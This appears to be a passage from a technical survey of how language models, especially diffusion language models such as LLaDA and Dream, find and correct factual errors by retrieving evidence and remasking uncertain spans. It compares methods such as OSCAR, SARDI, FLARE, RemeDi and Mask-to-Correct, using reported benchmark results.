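Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes a later one. DRAGIN finds the tokens that contributed most to the doubtful one and searches with those words in their original order. For "Pennsylvania", the query might include "Biden" and "attended", even if "Biden" came several sentences earlier. The query excludes the doubtful token because DRAGIN considers only the text before it.

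FLARE's query scored less than one point higher than using the previous sentence as the query, while DRAGIN's scored more than five points higher than FLARE's. Both remove the doubtful words, so the larger gain must come from how DRAGIN chooses among the remaining words. DRAGIN's method requires access to the model's attention weights, which many commercial services don't provide.

QuCo-RAG, by Min and colleagues, also leaves the suspected error out of the query. It reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and searches with only the subject and relation. For the sentence about Biden, the query would be "Joe Biden attended", the same query that masking the university's whole name would produce.

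QuCo-RAG beat the best competing method by 5.3 to 12.0 points on the OLMo-2 models, but it also changes when to search, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the query. It searches when a claim's subject and object never appear near each other in a large collection of training text, however confident the model is. This catches some confident errors, but not all. Texts about Biden's professorship mention both him and the University of Pennsylvania, so QuCo-RAG would probably not check the claim that he studied there.

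### OSCAR's comparison of queries

OSCAR uses the flagged span as its search query, including the two tokens it adds on each side. If the draft contains "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania before law school" and each word is one token, flagging "Pennsylvania" gives the query "University of Pennsylvania before law". The query omits Biden's name, but the model still has the user's question in its input when it fills the span again. The retriever, Contriever, returns one passage of up to 256 tokens.

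Shah and colleagues compared this query with the user's question. The scores are F1, which here measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the reference, averaged over TriviaQA and HotpotQA for LLaDA-8B:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval, without remasking | 53.5 |
| Remasking without retrieval | 60.8 |
| Remasking, with the user's question as query | 62.4 |
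| Remasking, with the span as query | 64.2 |

Remasking accounts for most of the improvement. Retrieving with the user's question adds 1.6 points, and using the flagged span as the query adds another 1.8.

Shah and colleagues report no intervals for this comparison. For remasking without retrieval, the standard deviations over three runs are 0.3 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on HotpotQA, both small compared with the 1.8-point difference. But the versions with retrieval may vary more, and repeated runs do not measure how much the result depends on the choice of 500 questions from each dataset.

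The span's advantage is also hard to explain. Answers to trivia questions are often just a name, so the query may contain nothing from the question, and a wrong name would lead the search to the wrong person. Shah and colleagues suggest that searching for each uncertain claim gives more specific evidence than searching for the whole question. But an answer with several flagged spans also gets several passages, so some of the gain may come from the extra evidence. Shah and colleagues did not test masked sentences, generated questions, or the user's question combined with the span.

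### SARDI

At every step, a diffusion model has a draft of its entire answer, including words it may still change. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this draft as a search query. Its system, SARDI, writes new answers rather than correcting finished ones, and it never changes a word once it has kept it. But like FLARE, it has to decide whether to include doubtful words in a query.

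SARDI first searches with the question alone. At each step, the probability of the token that the model predicts for a masked position i is its confidence cᵢ, and two thresholds determine what happens to the token:

- If cᵢ is at least the query threshold, the token goes into the next search query.
- If cᵢ is at least the commit threshold, the token becomes a permanent part of the answer.

When no token reaches the commit threshold, SARDI keeps the token with the highest confidence so the answer still progresses. It then searches with the question followed by the draft and replaces all the old passages with the new results. In most experiments, it used BM25 and retrieved seven passages.

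There are two thresholds because a wrong word usually does less damage in a query than in an answer. A token with a confidence of 0.2 is too uncertain to keep in the answer, but it may still help a search. Jünger and colleagues give the example "Which city is home to the museum that displays the Mona Lisa?" The question does not name the museum, so searching with it alone may miss the passage that places the Louvre in Paris. Once "Louvre" appears in the draft, the next search can find that passage. They call a name like this a bridge entity, because it connects the question to the fact that answers it.

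SARDI needs a model that writes out its reasoning, since a one-word answer would contain no bridge entities. Dream-7B almost never did this when given retrieved passages. Jünger and colleagues therefore trained it briefly on reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, and gave the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B the same training. These are exact-match scores, with a commit threshold of 0.9 for the diffusion model:

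| Dataset | Left-to-right, one search | Left-to-right, FLARE-style | Left-to-right, search after every token | Diffusion, one search | SARDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.5 | 46.6 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 57.8 |
| HotpotQA | 40.3 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| CofCA | 41.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 45.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.7 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 20.5 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 16.5 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 21.1 |

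All five datasets consist of multihop questions. CofCA and SynthWorlds-SM use invented facts, so a model cannot answer from memory. SARDI improved on a single search on all five datasets, although its 1.9-point gain on CofCA is close to the standard deviation of 1.6 reported for each score. Its main advantage over a left-to-right model that searched after every token was speed. On 2WikiMultihopQA, SARDI took 0.39 seconds per question, while the left-to-right model took 1.26 seconds.

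The FLARE-style system did worse than a single search on HotpotQA, CofCA and SynthWorlds-SM. Jünger and colleagues describe it as using the low-confidence spans themselves as queries, whereas FLARE removes those words and searches with the rest of the sentence. The result is therefore better evidence about searching with bare spans than about FLARE's masked queries.

The passages retrieved by the FLARE-style system are consistent with this reading. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its final search returned 27% of the passages needed to answer the question, compared with 81% for SARDI. Over all its searches, it found 82%, about the same as SARDI's 83%. Jünger and colleagues note that a targeted query is meant to find only part of the evidence, so a low figure for one search is not necessarily a fault. But if each search replaces the earlier passages, as in FLARE, the model may no longer have the evidence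 for the first part of the question when it reaches the last part.

### Including the least certain words

Jünger and colleagues tested whether SARDI should leave uncertain tokens out of the query by raising the query threshold from 0, which includes every predicted token, to 0.9, which includes only tokens confident enough to keep:

| Query threshold | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds-SM |
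|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| 0.1 | 58.1 | 48.1 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| 0.9 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |

Thresholds of 0 and 0.1 score about the same, so including the least certain tokens makes no noticeable difference. Removing everything below 0.5 clearly lowers the scores.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a single search scored 43.7. Adding only confident words from the draft to the query raised the score to 53.2, and adding the uncertain words as well raised it to 57.8. About two-thirds of SARDI's gain therefore did not depend on searching with uncertain words.

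### Why FLARE and SARDI disagree

FLARE gained 2.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA by masking words with a probability below 0.4, but SARDI's score on the same dataset fell from 57.8 to 56.6 when it left out words below that threshold. The systems differ in several ways that could explain this difference, and no experiment has varied all of them separately.

Part of the disagreement may come from what masking removes. FLARE masks the uncertain words in a complete sentence. Most of the words may be certain, so the query still has a subject and a verb. SARDI searches from its first step, before any of the answer is in place, when the model may be uncertain about nearly every word. A high threshold then removes most of the draft and leaves little more than the question. Words in SARDI often have low confidence only because the surrounding words are still missing, and Jünger and colleagues did not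 report how many of the uncertain words were wrong. A finished answer with one flagged span is closer to FLARE's situation, so SARDI's result is weak evidence for leaving a suspected error in a correction query.

SARDI also includes the question in every query, whereas FLARE, after the first sentence on 2WikiMultihopQA, searches with only the masked draft. Jünger and colleagues say that the question anchors the search when early predictions are poor, but they did not test SARDI without it. In the calculation about Biden, adding the user's request kept the search from drifting to the history of the university, but the wrong word still favoured the professorship over the Delaware degree.

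Related experiments suggest that a poor draft can harm a search even when the query also includes the original claim. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a short document about a claim, then averaged the embeddings of the claim and the document to form the query. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, Contriever found 26.8% of the relevant evidence in its first five results with the claim alone and 37.3% with the document added. The gain came from documents with at least one sentence that followed from the true evidence, where Contriever found 40.0%. With the other documents it found 23.4%, less than with the claim alone.

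The comparison is imperfect because the 26.8% covers all the claims, and the claims with poor documents may have been harder to search for anyway. Still, Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven models and three datasets. A draft was most useful when the model already knew the relevant facts, and it is less likely to know the facts behind a flagged span.

Jünger and colleagues also point to parallel drafting as an explanation. An early mistake by a left-to-right model can affect everything that follows in the sentence. A diffusion model makes several predictions at once, so an error in one does not directly cause errors in the others. Jünger and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, because their FLARE-style system differed from SARDI in both its query and its model.

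Parallel predictions can combine parts of different names. The paper's example is "Albert Newton", a mixture of Albert Einstein and Isaac Newton. Jünger and colleagues measured how strongly neighbouring words in names depended on each other in Dream-7B. The dependence was 0.060 when the model had all the relevant passages and 0.588 when it had none. Mixed names are therefore most likely when the passages are poor, which is also when a good search query is most needed.

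Drafting ahead helped SARDI find evidence sooner. A quarter of the way through an answer on 2WikiMultihopQA, its passages included 19 percentage points more of the required evidence than those of the left-to-right systems. By the end, a left-to-right model that searched after every token had caught up, so the main benefit of drafting the whole answer is finding the evidence earlier.

A more specific reason to keep doubtful words is that some of them are bridge entities. If the model is only 30% sure that the museum is the Louvre, masking the name removes the best clue to the city. SARDI's results by question type, with a commit threshold of 0.95, support this. On compositional questions, which chain one fact to another, SARDI scored 45.3, compared with 16.6 for a single search. On inference questions it scored 37.5, compared with 14.0. On simple comparisons, where the question already names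 everything the search needs, it scored 84.6, compared with 85.6. But these figures do not show that doubtful bridge entities caused the gains, because they compare SARDI with a single search, and Jünger and colleagues did not break down the effect of the query threshold by question type.

Bridge entities alone also cannot explain the disagreement, because FLARE benefited from masking on the same kind of question. The difference may depend on when the name appears. For the question about the founder of Versus, FLARE first writes a sentence identifying him as Gianni Versace, so its next draft can begin with his name. If the model is sure of the name by then, masking removes only the doubtful details of his death. In SARDI's draft, the founder and the details can both be uncertain at once. For a flagged span in a finished answer, it would therefore make sense to keep a doubtful name if later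 claims depend on it, and to mask it if the search is meant to find that name. None of these experiments tested this rule.

The number of retrieved passages probably matters too. FLARE used only two on 2WikiMultihopQA, the most that fit in the model's input, so one misleading passage would make up half the evidence. SARDI used seven, so a wrong word could bring in an irrelevant passage without pushing out the right one. In the Biden example, the passage about the Delaware degree ranked second when the query contained the error. That is good enough for SARDI but not for OSCAR, which uses only one passage per span.

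Jünger and colleagues found that SARDI's final search on 2WikiMultihopQA returned 66% of the required evidence with three passages, 81% with seven and 86% with fifteen. They varied the query threshold only with seven passages, so it is unknown whether masking would help SARDI if it took one or two. Taking more passages also has a drawback, which Kim and Ye (2026) point out in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models*: noisy or conflicting passages can make a diffusion model's output worse.

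## Masking and refilling spans in diffusion language models

Once a search has returned a passage, the model still has to write the doubtful words again. A diffusion model can do this in place, since filling masked positions is what it learned to do in training. OSCAR's correction stage has five steps:

1. Choose one of the eight chains as the base answer.
2. Extend each flagged span by two tokens on either side.
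3. Replace the tokens in the span with masks and freeze all the others.
4. Add the passage to the model's input, next to the user's question.
5. Fill the masks over eight steps.

### Choosing the base answer

OSCAR starts from the chain that agrees most with the others. Shah and colleagues take each token in a chain, find the share of chains with the same token at that position, and add up the shares:

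agreement = p̂₁(y₁) + p̂₂(y₂) + … + p̂_L(y_L)

In the earlier example, all eight chains contained "Biden", seven contained "attended" and five contained "Pennsylvania". Over these three positions, a chain with all three words scores 1 + 0.875 + 0.625 = 2.5. A chain with "Delaware" in place of "Pennsylvania" scores 2.125, because only two chains contained "Delaware". OSCAR would therefore probably start from a chain with "Pennsylvania", the wrong university.

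OSCAR is about to mask the wrong name, so the name itself does little harm at this point. But a chain that contains "Pennsylvania" is also more likely to mention Philadelphia, and such related words stay in the answer unless OSCAR flags them too.

Another option would be to take the most common token at every position, but unlike choosing a whole chain, this can join the beginning of one chain's sentence to the end of another's.

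### Refilling the span

Suppose the base answer contains "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania before law school", each word is one token, and OSCAR has flagged "Pennsylvania". After extending the span by two tokens on either side, OSCAR masks "University of Pennsylvania before law", which leaves:

Joe Biden attended the □ □ □ □ □ school

The aim is to find the most probable text for the gap, given everything around it:

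ŷₛ = argmax p(yₐ, …, y_b | y* outside s, eₛ, q)

Here, s is the span from position a to position b, y* is the base answer, eₛ is the passage for this span, and q is the user's question. "Argmax" means choosing the tokens with the highest probability. In the example, a is 5 and b is 9, and the frozen words are "Joe Biden attended the" and "school". If the passage reports that Biden graduated from the University of Delaware, the model should give "University of Delaware before law" a higher probability than the old wording. The new text fits the five masks exactly, and only one word changes.

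The model cannot compare every possible text, because a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens gives over 10²² ways to fill five masks. Instead, it fills the gap gradually, starting with the position where it is most confident and continuing in random order. Each choice affects later ones, so the result may not be the most probable text overall.

Using more steps improves the result, but each doubling helps less. LLaDA's F1 on the question-answering datasets was 65.4 with two steps, 67.8 with four, 69.0 with eight and 69.2 with sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen steps nearly doubles the refilling time, so Shah and colleagues use eight.

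### Retrieval and cost

For each flagged span, the model gets only Contriever's top passage from the 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The passage is at most 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, so it covers only a small part of a long article. If Contriever retrieves the part about Biden's Senate career, the model has no evidence about his education.

Generating eight chains takes about 1.2 times as long as generating one answer, and refilling adds another 0.1, for a total of about 1.3 times. Peak memory rises from 19.2 to 32.1 gigabytes, or 1.67 times. The eight chains require about eight times as much calculation as one, but they take little extra time because the hardware processes them together. A server already at capacity would probably slow down more. The total has no separate entry for the search, which would add time when retrieval is used.

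### Which spans to mask

Shah and colleagues compared OSCAR with simpler ways of using the chains. The scores are F1 for LLaDA, averaged over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA:

| Method | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 62.9 | |
| Choosing the best chain, without correction | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| Refilling random spans | 62.8 | −0.1 |
| Majority vote at each position | 65.1 | +2.2 |
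| Locating uncertain spans, with untargeted correction | 65.4 | +2.5 |
| Full OSCAR | 69.0 | +6.1 |

OSCAR's score of 69.0 is the average of its results without retrieval on the three datasets, so the comparison mostly tests the choice of what to mask rather than the use of evidence. The average also understates the effect on questions where OSCAR intervened, because it includes CommonsenseQA, the control, which stayed at 85.4. TriviaQA rose from 58.2 to 68.9 and HotpotQA from 45.2 to 52.7.

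Refilling random spans had almost no effect on the score. Either the model mostly wrote the same words again, or its corrections and its new errors cancelled out. Shah and colleagues do not report how many words changed, so it is unclear which happened.

The majority vote uses the eight chains without refilling anything. In the running example, it would keep "Pennsylvania", which has five of the eight votes. OSCAR scores 3.9 points higher than the vote, which suggests that the model can sometimes recover the right answer when most chains got it wrong. Part of the difference may come from the vote's tendency to mix words from differently phrased chains.

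The 3.6-point difference between OSCAR and "untargeted" correction is harder to explain because Shah and colleagues do not define "untargeted". The difference could come from the choice of spans or from how the model refills them.

### How much to mask

OSCAR's results depend on how much of the answer it masks:

| Share remasked | 5% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
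| F1 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 |

Masking too little in OSCAR leaves many errors in place, while masking too much exposes correct words to new errors and removes context that the model needs to fill the gaps. For example, masking 40% of a 50-token answer leaves only 30 of its tokens as context. Even so, every setting scored higher than ordinary generation, which scored 62.9.

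The share of positions remasked matches the flagging threshold almost exactly. For example, when OSCAR flags the top 10% of positions, the table lists 10% as remasked. This is surprising because extending the spans should increase the share. The figures may count only the flagged tokens, in which case OSCAR masks more of each answer than the table shows.

Shah and colleagues also varied how far OSCAR extends each span and the shortest span it keeps:

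| Tokens added on each side | Shortest span kept | F1 | Reduction in unsupported text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.8 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 67.4 | 35.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 69.0 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 67.9 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 68.3 | 45.8% |

In OSCAR, extending the masked span by up to two tokens on each side improved both F1 and the removal of unsupported text. Adding a third token on each side removed more unsupported text but lowered F1 by 0.7 points. A wider span is more likely to cover the whole error, but it also contains more correct words that the model has to write again.

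F1 falls when the model replaces a correct word with a synonym that is not in the reference. The amount of unsupported text falls whenever the model removes an unsupported statement, even if the new wording is only vaguer. For example, changing "the University of Pennsylvania" to "a university near home" would improve this second measure without supplying the right name.

The measures also appear to come from different datasets. The 41.1% reduction is for RAGTruth, whose texts are long, while the F1 scores come from the question-answering datasets. A flagged token and three neighbours on each side may make up an entire short trivia answer, but they are a small part of a RAGTruth summary. The best width for short answers may therefore be too narrow for long texts.

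On RAGTruth, OSCAR reduced unsupported text by 38.4% in answers to questions, 41.2% in summaries and 43.7% in descriptions of data. To check that it was not simply deleting content, Shah and colleagues also measured FactScore, which estimates the share of an answer's claims that are supported. They report a gain of 0.072 in their main results but 0.148 elsewhere for the same number of chains, so it is clearer that FactScore rose than by how much.

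OSCAR's default settings are those that scored best in these comparisons, which use the same datasets as the main results. Shah and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose the settings, so OSCAR may do slightly worse on new questions.

### When the gap has the wrong length

OSCAR replaces each token it removes with one mask. "Delaware" fits where "Pennsylvania" was, if each is one token, but many corrections are shorter or longer than the error. Suppose the answer says Biden got his law degree from "the University of Pennsylvania in 1968", and OSCAR masks "University of Pennsylvania in 1968". The correct text, "Syracuse University in 1968", is one token shorter. The model has to fill the extra position, perhaps with a harmless comma but perhaps with an invented detail.

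A gap that is too short is worse, because the model may have to leave out part of the correct answer. Extending the span lets the model make some room by shortening the wording around the name, but this means rewriting text that was already right.

Shah and colleagues did not test the effect of gap length, but research on filling gaps in code suggests that it matters. In *DreamOn* (2026), DreamCoder-7B, a diffusion model for code, did much worse with fixed gaps of 4 to 64 masks than with gaps of exactly the right length. After training that let it add and delete masks as it wrote, it did nearly as well as with the right length. When it could not delete masks, it tended to fill every position in a long gap, adding unnecessary text.

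Other methods estimate the length before filling the gap. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) does this without additional training, by correcting the model's bias towards certain lengths. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) trains a small network to predict the length from the model's internal state. The model then fills gaps of several candidate lengths in parallel, and the method chooses between the results using a score based on how well each one fits the text after the gap. OSCAR could adopt a method like this, but it would have to move the frozen words to make room.

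### When the surrounding text depends on the error

Freezing the rest of the answer also freezes any words that depend on the error. Suppose the sentence continues "and enjoyed living in Philadelphia" and OSCAR flags only the university. The model is then more likely to write the old university name again because "Philadelphia" is still in the sentence. Even if the model writes "Delaware" instead, "Philadelphia" stays in the answer.

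Shah and colleagues come closest to this problem in their tests of span width. Extending a span removes a few words that may depend on the error, but "Philadelphia" may be a sentence or a paragraph away. A system would have to trace which later claims rest on the wrong one and mask those too. Shah and colleagues did not compare freezing the rest of the answer with masking related claims elsewhere.

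Flagging both the university and the city may not solve the problem. In OSCAR's formula, the model fills each span while seeing the base answer outside that span, so the other flagged span still contains its old text. The old "Philadelphia" and "Pennsylvania" then support each other. Each span also has its own passage. If one passage describes Biden's degree from Delaware and the other describes his professorship in Pennsylvania, the model can follow both correctly and still produce a contradictory answer.

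Correcting the spans one at a time, with earlier corrections visible to the model, could reduce these contradictions, but the result would then depend on the order of correction. OSCAR has no final check for consistency, and Shah and colleagues did not count contradictions between corrected spans.

Predicting tokens in parallel can also mix names inside one gap, as in "Syracuse of Delaware". *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) notes that positions filled in the same step may not follow the same source. With eight steps, OSCAR can fill a five-token span one token at a time, but if a span has more than eight tokens, at least one step must fill more than one.

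### Remasking without retrieval

Most research on remasking tries to improve the model's own predictions without using a retrieved passage. Diffusion models normally keep a token once they have written it, even if the words that follow show it to be wrong. Remasking lets them predict it again with more of the answer in place. The system resets a doubtful token to a mask instead of directly substituting another token, as *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) also proposes.

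Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, trained a model called RemeDi to choose which tokens to remask. They started from LLaDA and added a small network that gives every position a confidence score. At each step, RemeDi keeps the tokens with the highest scores and masks the rest, including tokens it wrote earlier. It keeps more tokens at each step, so it still finishes the answer.

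To train the confidence score, Huang and colleagues masked part of each text and replaced up to 10% of the remaining tokens with random ones. The network learned to give high scores to original tokens and low scores to replacements. For masked positions, the target was the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A second stage of training rewarded the model for good final answers. Random tokens are probably easier to spot than a plausible wrong name, so a network that detects them may still miss factual errors.

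RemeDi scored 89.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 73.2% on the programming test HumanEval, while LLaDA scored 78.3% and 45.7%. But RemeDi had also trained on millions of additional examples. In a smaller experiment that compared ordinary training with remasking training on the same data, remasking added 0.5 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, 1.8 on HumanEval (about three of its 164 problems) and 0.6 on MBPP, another programming test.

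RemeDi can also work around a fixed number of positions. In one example, it inserted "again" before "bounces" by masking the two tokens that made up "bounces" and rewriting the phrase. In others, it merged two tokens into one or split one into two. These changes are possible because the text after them is still partly masked. OSCAR edits a finished answer with frozen words on both sides of the gap, so it can make such changes only inside the gap.

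*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) also controls remasking, but with a much smaller addition. It leaves LLaDA unchanged and trains a separate network with about 0.3 million parameters to choose which positions to fill, keep or mask again. The network's inputs include LLaDA's confidence, the position in the answer and LLaDA's internal state. The training reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

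The benefit was greatest when LLaDA had few steps in which to write 256 tokens. The table compares ReMaRL on GSM8K with the usual method, which writes blocks of 32 tokens and fills the most confident positions first:

| Steps | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 20.9 | 31.7 | 45.1 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| ReMaRL | 53.6 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

With eight steps, the model has to write an average of 32 new tokens per step. As a result, many do not fit together, but the model can repair these by remasking them. In a shorter training run with eight steps, ReMaRL scored 50.0 with remasking and 38.3 without it, so remasking accounted for a large part of the advantage. With 256 steps, when the model could write one token at a time, ReMaRL's lead was less than three points.

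Shibaev and colleagues tested remasking only on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer and provide the reward, so their results do not show that it can correct a wrong university. They note that open-ended text would need a different reward. Because LLaDA's own predictions stay the same, choosing better positions cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

### How often remasking changes the text

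Several training-free methods remask tokens that have low probability given the surrounding text. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them, WINO, Saber and COVER, on mathematics and code with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Because earlier comparisons had often used a weak baseline, it compares each method with Fast-dLLM, which fills every position above a confidence threshold and never remasks.

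With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, remasking made little difference. WINO's best results averaged 0.4 percentage points above Fast-dLLM's on LLaDA and 0.5 points above on Dream. Saber gained 1.3 points on LLaDA and nothing on Dream, while COVER lost 0.7 points on LLaDA and gained 0.8 on Dream. All three also took longer to run. With blocks of 128 tokens, WINO gained 1.3 to 1.5 points but still scored below Fast-dLLM with shorter blocks. Frković and colleagues conclude that remasking was repairing damage caused by the long blocks.

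The gains were small mainly because the model usually refilled remasked positions with the same token. *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026), the paper that introduced COVER, calls this a flip-flop. With WINO, it happened at about 75% to 90% of remasked positions on LLaDA and 80% to 95% on Dream. The rates were almost the same for right and wrong answers (74.6% and 77.9% on GSM8K).

Frković and colleagues then checked whether WINO was choosing the wrong tokens. WINO estimates how probable each token would be if it were masked. They replaced this estimate with an exact calculation, masking every candidate token separately and running the model again each time. This took about 14 times as many model calls and gave no better results. WINO was already finding the same tokens as the exact method, but the model rarely predicted anything different for them.

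They also tested whether the model kept restoring the old token because its neighbours were frozen. Along with each doubtful token, they remasked one or two tokens on either side, or the tokens that the model had written in the same step or the next. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, and flip-flops often became more common. This is evidence against the idea that clearing a few nearby words is enough to change the model's answer. It does not settle the case of "Philadelphia", because they did not look for distant words that depended on a factual error.

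OSCAR's results are more favourable. Extending the span from no extra tokens to two on each side raised F1 by 3.2 points, although the minimum span length also changed. Even without any retrieved passage, OSCAR gained 6.1 points on LLaDA, the model that usually restored the old token in the re-evaluation. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since OSCAR was tested on factual questions with short answers and the re-evaluation used mathematics and code. The choice of positions may also matter. OSCAR masks positions where the chains disagree, so the model has already produced at least one alternative there, whereas a token with low confidence may still be the model's best guess every time.

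Correction may also help more when the model chooses positions partly at random, as Frković and colleagues found with WINO. Adding WINO to dUltra, which chooses positions this way, raised accuracy by about 3.2 points with only two extra model calls. OSCAR's chains also use random orders, so they may contain errors that are easy to repair. But choosing the best chain without correction scored the same as ordinary generation, which suggests that OSCAR was not simply correcting errors caused by its own random orders. Shah and colleagues do not report how often OSCAR's refilled spans differ from the originals, which would help to resolve this.

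### Remasking with visual evidence

A model that sees the same information when it refills a gap is likely to write the same thing again. *BackPlay* (2026), another remasking method, therefore waits until other parts of the text have had time to change before it remasks a position again. Retrieval changes the input more directly, because a retrieved passage about Delaware can make the correct name more probable even when the rest of the answer stays the same.

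*When Diffusion Language Models Hesitate*, presented at ICML 2026, applies this idea to images. Diffusion models that describe images encode the image once, before they start writing. As they fill in the description, they can drift towards what such descriptions usually contain. For example, a model might mention a toaster in a kitchen that has none, because descriptions of kitchens often include one.

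The paper's method, Visual-Guided Refinement (VGR), tracks the model's confidence in each token across generation steps. Confidence in words that match the picture tends to settle smoothly, while confidence in hallucinated words fluctuates. VGR flags the spans with strong fluctuations, extracts evidence for them from the picture, and remasks them in place. In tests on image captioning and hallucination, it reduced errors, recovered more details, and achieved the best results among diffusion models of this type.

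One advantage of VGR over OSCAR is that it takes its evidence from the picture the answer is supposed to describe, so it doesn't risk retrieving an irrelevant passage from a large collection. But like OSCAR, it looks for evidence only where the model seems uncertain, so it would miss a toaster that isn't in the picture if the model was sure of it from the start.

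## Rewriting flagged claims with left-to-right models

A left-to-right model cannot refill a gap as a diffusion model does, because it sees only the words before the gap. Let a be the text before the gap, b the text after it, and g the words that might fill it. The probability of a filling is then proportional to the product of two factors:

p(g | a, b) ∝ p(g | a) · p(b | a, g)

A left-to-right model generates text using only p(g | a), the probability of the gap text g given the text a before it. In the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of □ in the state he later represented in the Senate", suppose the model gives "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.5 and "Delaware" 0.2 based on the words before the gap. It will probably write "Pennsylvania". But if the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.001 after "Pennsylvania" and 0.01 after "Delaware", the products are 0.0005 and 0.002,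 so the whole sentence is four times as likely with "Delaware". The model can compute this product for any candidate it is given, but it cannot use the product directly to generate candidates.

FLARE avoids the problem by rewriting each sentence before anything follows it. In a finished answer, the text after the error already exists, so the system has to put the whole passage into the model's input and have the model write it out again. There are three main ways to do this:

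- mask part of a claim and have a trained corrector write the claim with the gap filled;
- prompt a general model to edit the text so that it agrees with a passage;
- split the answer into claims, rewrite the refuted ones, and work them back into the answer.

OSCAR freezes the words that were right, whereas these methods can only encourage the model to copy them or check afterwards that it did.

### Training a corrector on masked claims

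Large collections of false claims paired with their corrections are rare. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) avoided the need for such pairs by using FEVER, a dataset whose claims come with evidence from Wikipedia. They hid some of the words in each claim and trained a small model, T5, to restore them from the evidence. T5's encoder reads the masked claim and the evidence in both directions, and its decoder writes the full claim from left to right. To correct a new claim, a separate masker hides the doubtful words and T5 fills the gaps.

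The simplest masker hides every word of the claim that does not occur in the evidence. If the evidence is "Biden graduated from the University of Delaware", the masker turns "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" into "□ Biden □ the University of □". It hides "attended" as well as the error, because the evidence has "graduated from" instead. If the search instead returns a passage about Biden's professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, the masker leaves "Pennsylvania" in place, so T5 has no gap where it could correct the error.

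Thorne and Vlachos also tried maskers based on a verifier. One of them, LIME, removes words from the claim and measures how much the verdict changes. Human raters then judged 200 outputs from each system:

| System | Supported by evidence | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real corrections, with the right evidence | 88.9% | 68.9% |
| Trained on real corrections, with retrieved evidence | 64.7% | 48.9% |
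| Trained on random masks, word-comparison masks in use | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| Trained on random masks, LIME masks in use | 42.2% | 24.0% |
| Word-comparison masks in training and in use | 38.0% | 20.0% |
| BERT filling the masks without evidence | 20.7% | 15.0% |

Training on random masks raised the share of corrected errors from 20% to 40%, probably because it gave the model more varied gaps to fill. Retrieval was a large source of failure. Even a corrector trained on real corrections lost 20 points when it had to use retrieved passages.

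Many of the other failures came from the masks. When a masker hid too much, the corrector changed the subject of the claim, turning one about the length of Maria Theresa's reign into one about her date of birth. Maskers also hid the wrong words and left the error in place. In "Ghost, the film was released in 1994", the masker hid everything except the incorrect "in 1994". One verifier-based masker hid nothing in 41% of claims when it worked from retrieved evidence, so T5 copied them.

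*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) criticizes this kind of test because a model can score a success by writing the right answer from memory when the passage does not contain it. The paper therefore supplies a passage known to settle each claim, and requires the model to leave the claim unchanged if the passage already agrees with it. The criticism applies less to Thorne and Vlachos's human ratings, which counted a correction only if the evidence supported it.

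### Mask-to-Correct

Large language models made it possible to drop the training. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, present a method that makes many small corrections to a claim and keeps the best one. Mask-to-Correct has four steps:

1. It retrieves three passages about the claim.
2. It makes up to ten masked versions of the claim, each with a different word or phrase hidden.
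3. A language model receives the original claim, one masked version and the passages, and writes the claim with the gap filled.
4. A scoring formula compares the results with one another and with the original claim, and the highest score wins.

To choose what to mask, the method looks for phrases that are close in meaning to the claim but different from those it has already chosen. For each remaining phrase v, it computes

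score(v) = α · sim(x, v) − (1 − α) · max sim(v, s)

where x is the claim, s runs over the phrases chosen so far, sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and α is 0.3. Suppose it has already chosen "University of Pennsylvania". If "Pennsylvania" has a similarity of 0.6 to the claim and 0.8 to the chosen phrase, it scores 0.18 − 0.56 = −0.38. If "Joe Biden" has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, it scores 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01, so it comes next.

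This formula doesn't measure whether a phrase is false or whether the model was unsure of it. Mask-to-Correct could therefore repair a confident error that OSCAR would never flag, if the passages contradict it. But it runs a search and several model calls for every claim, including the correct ones.

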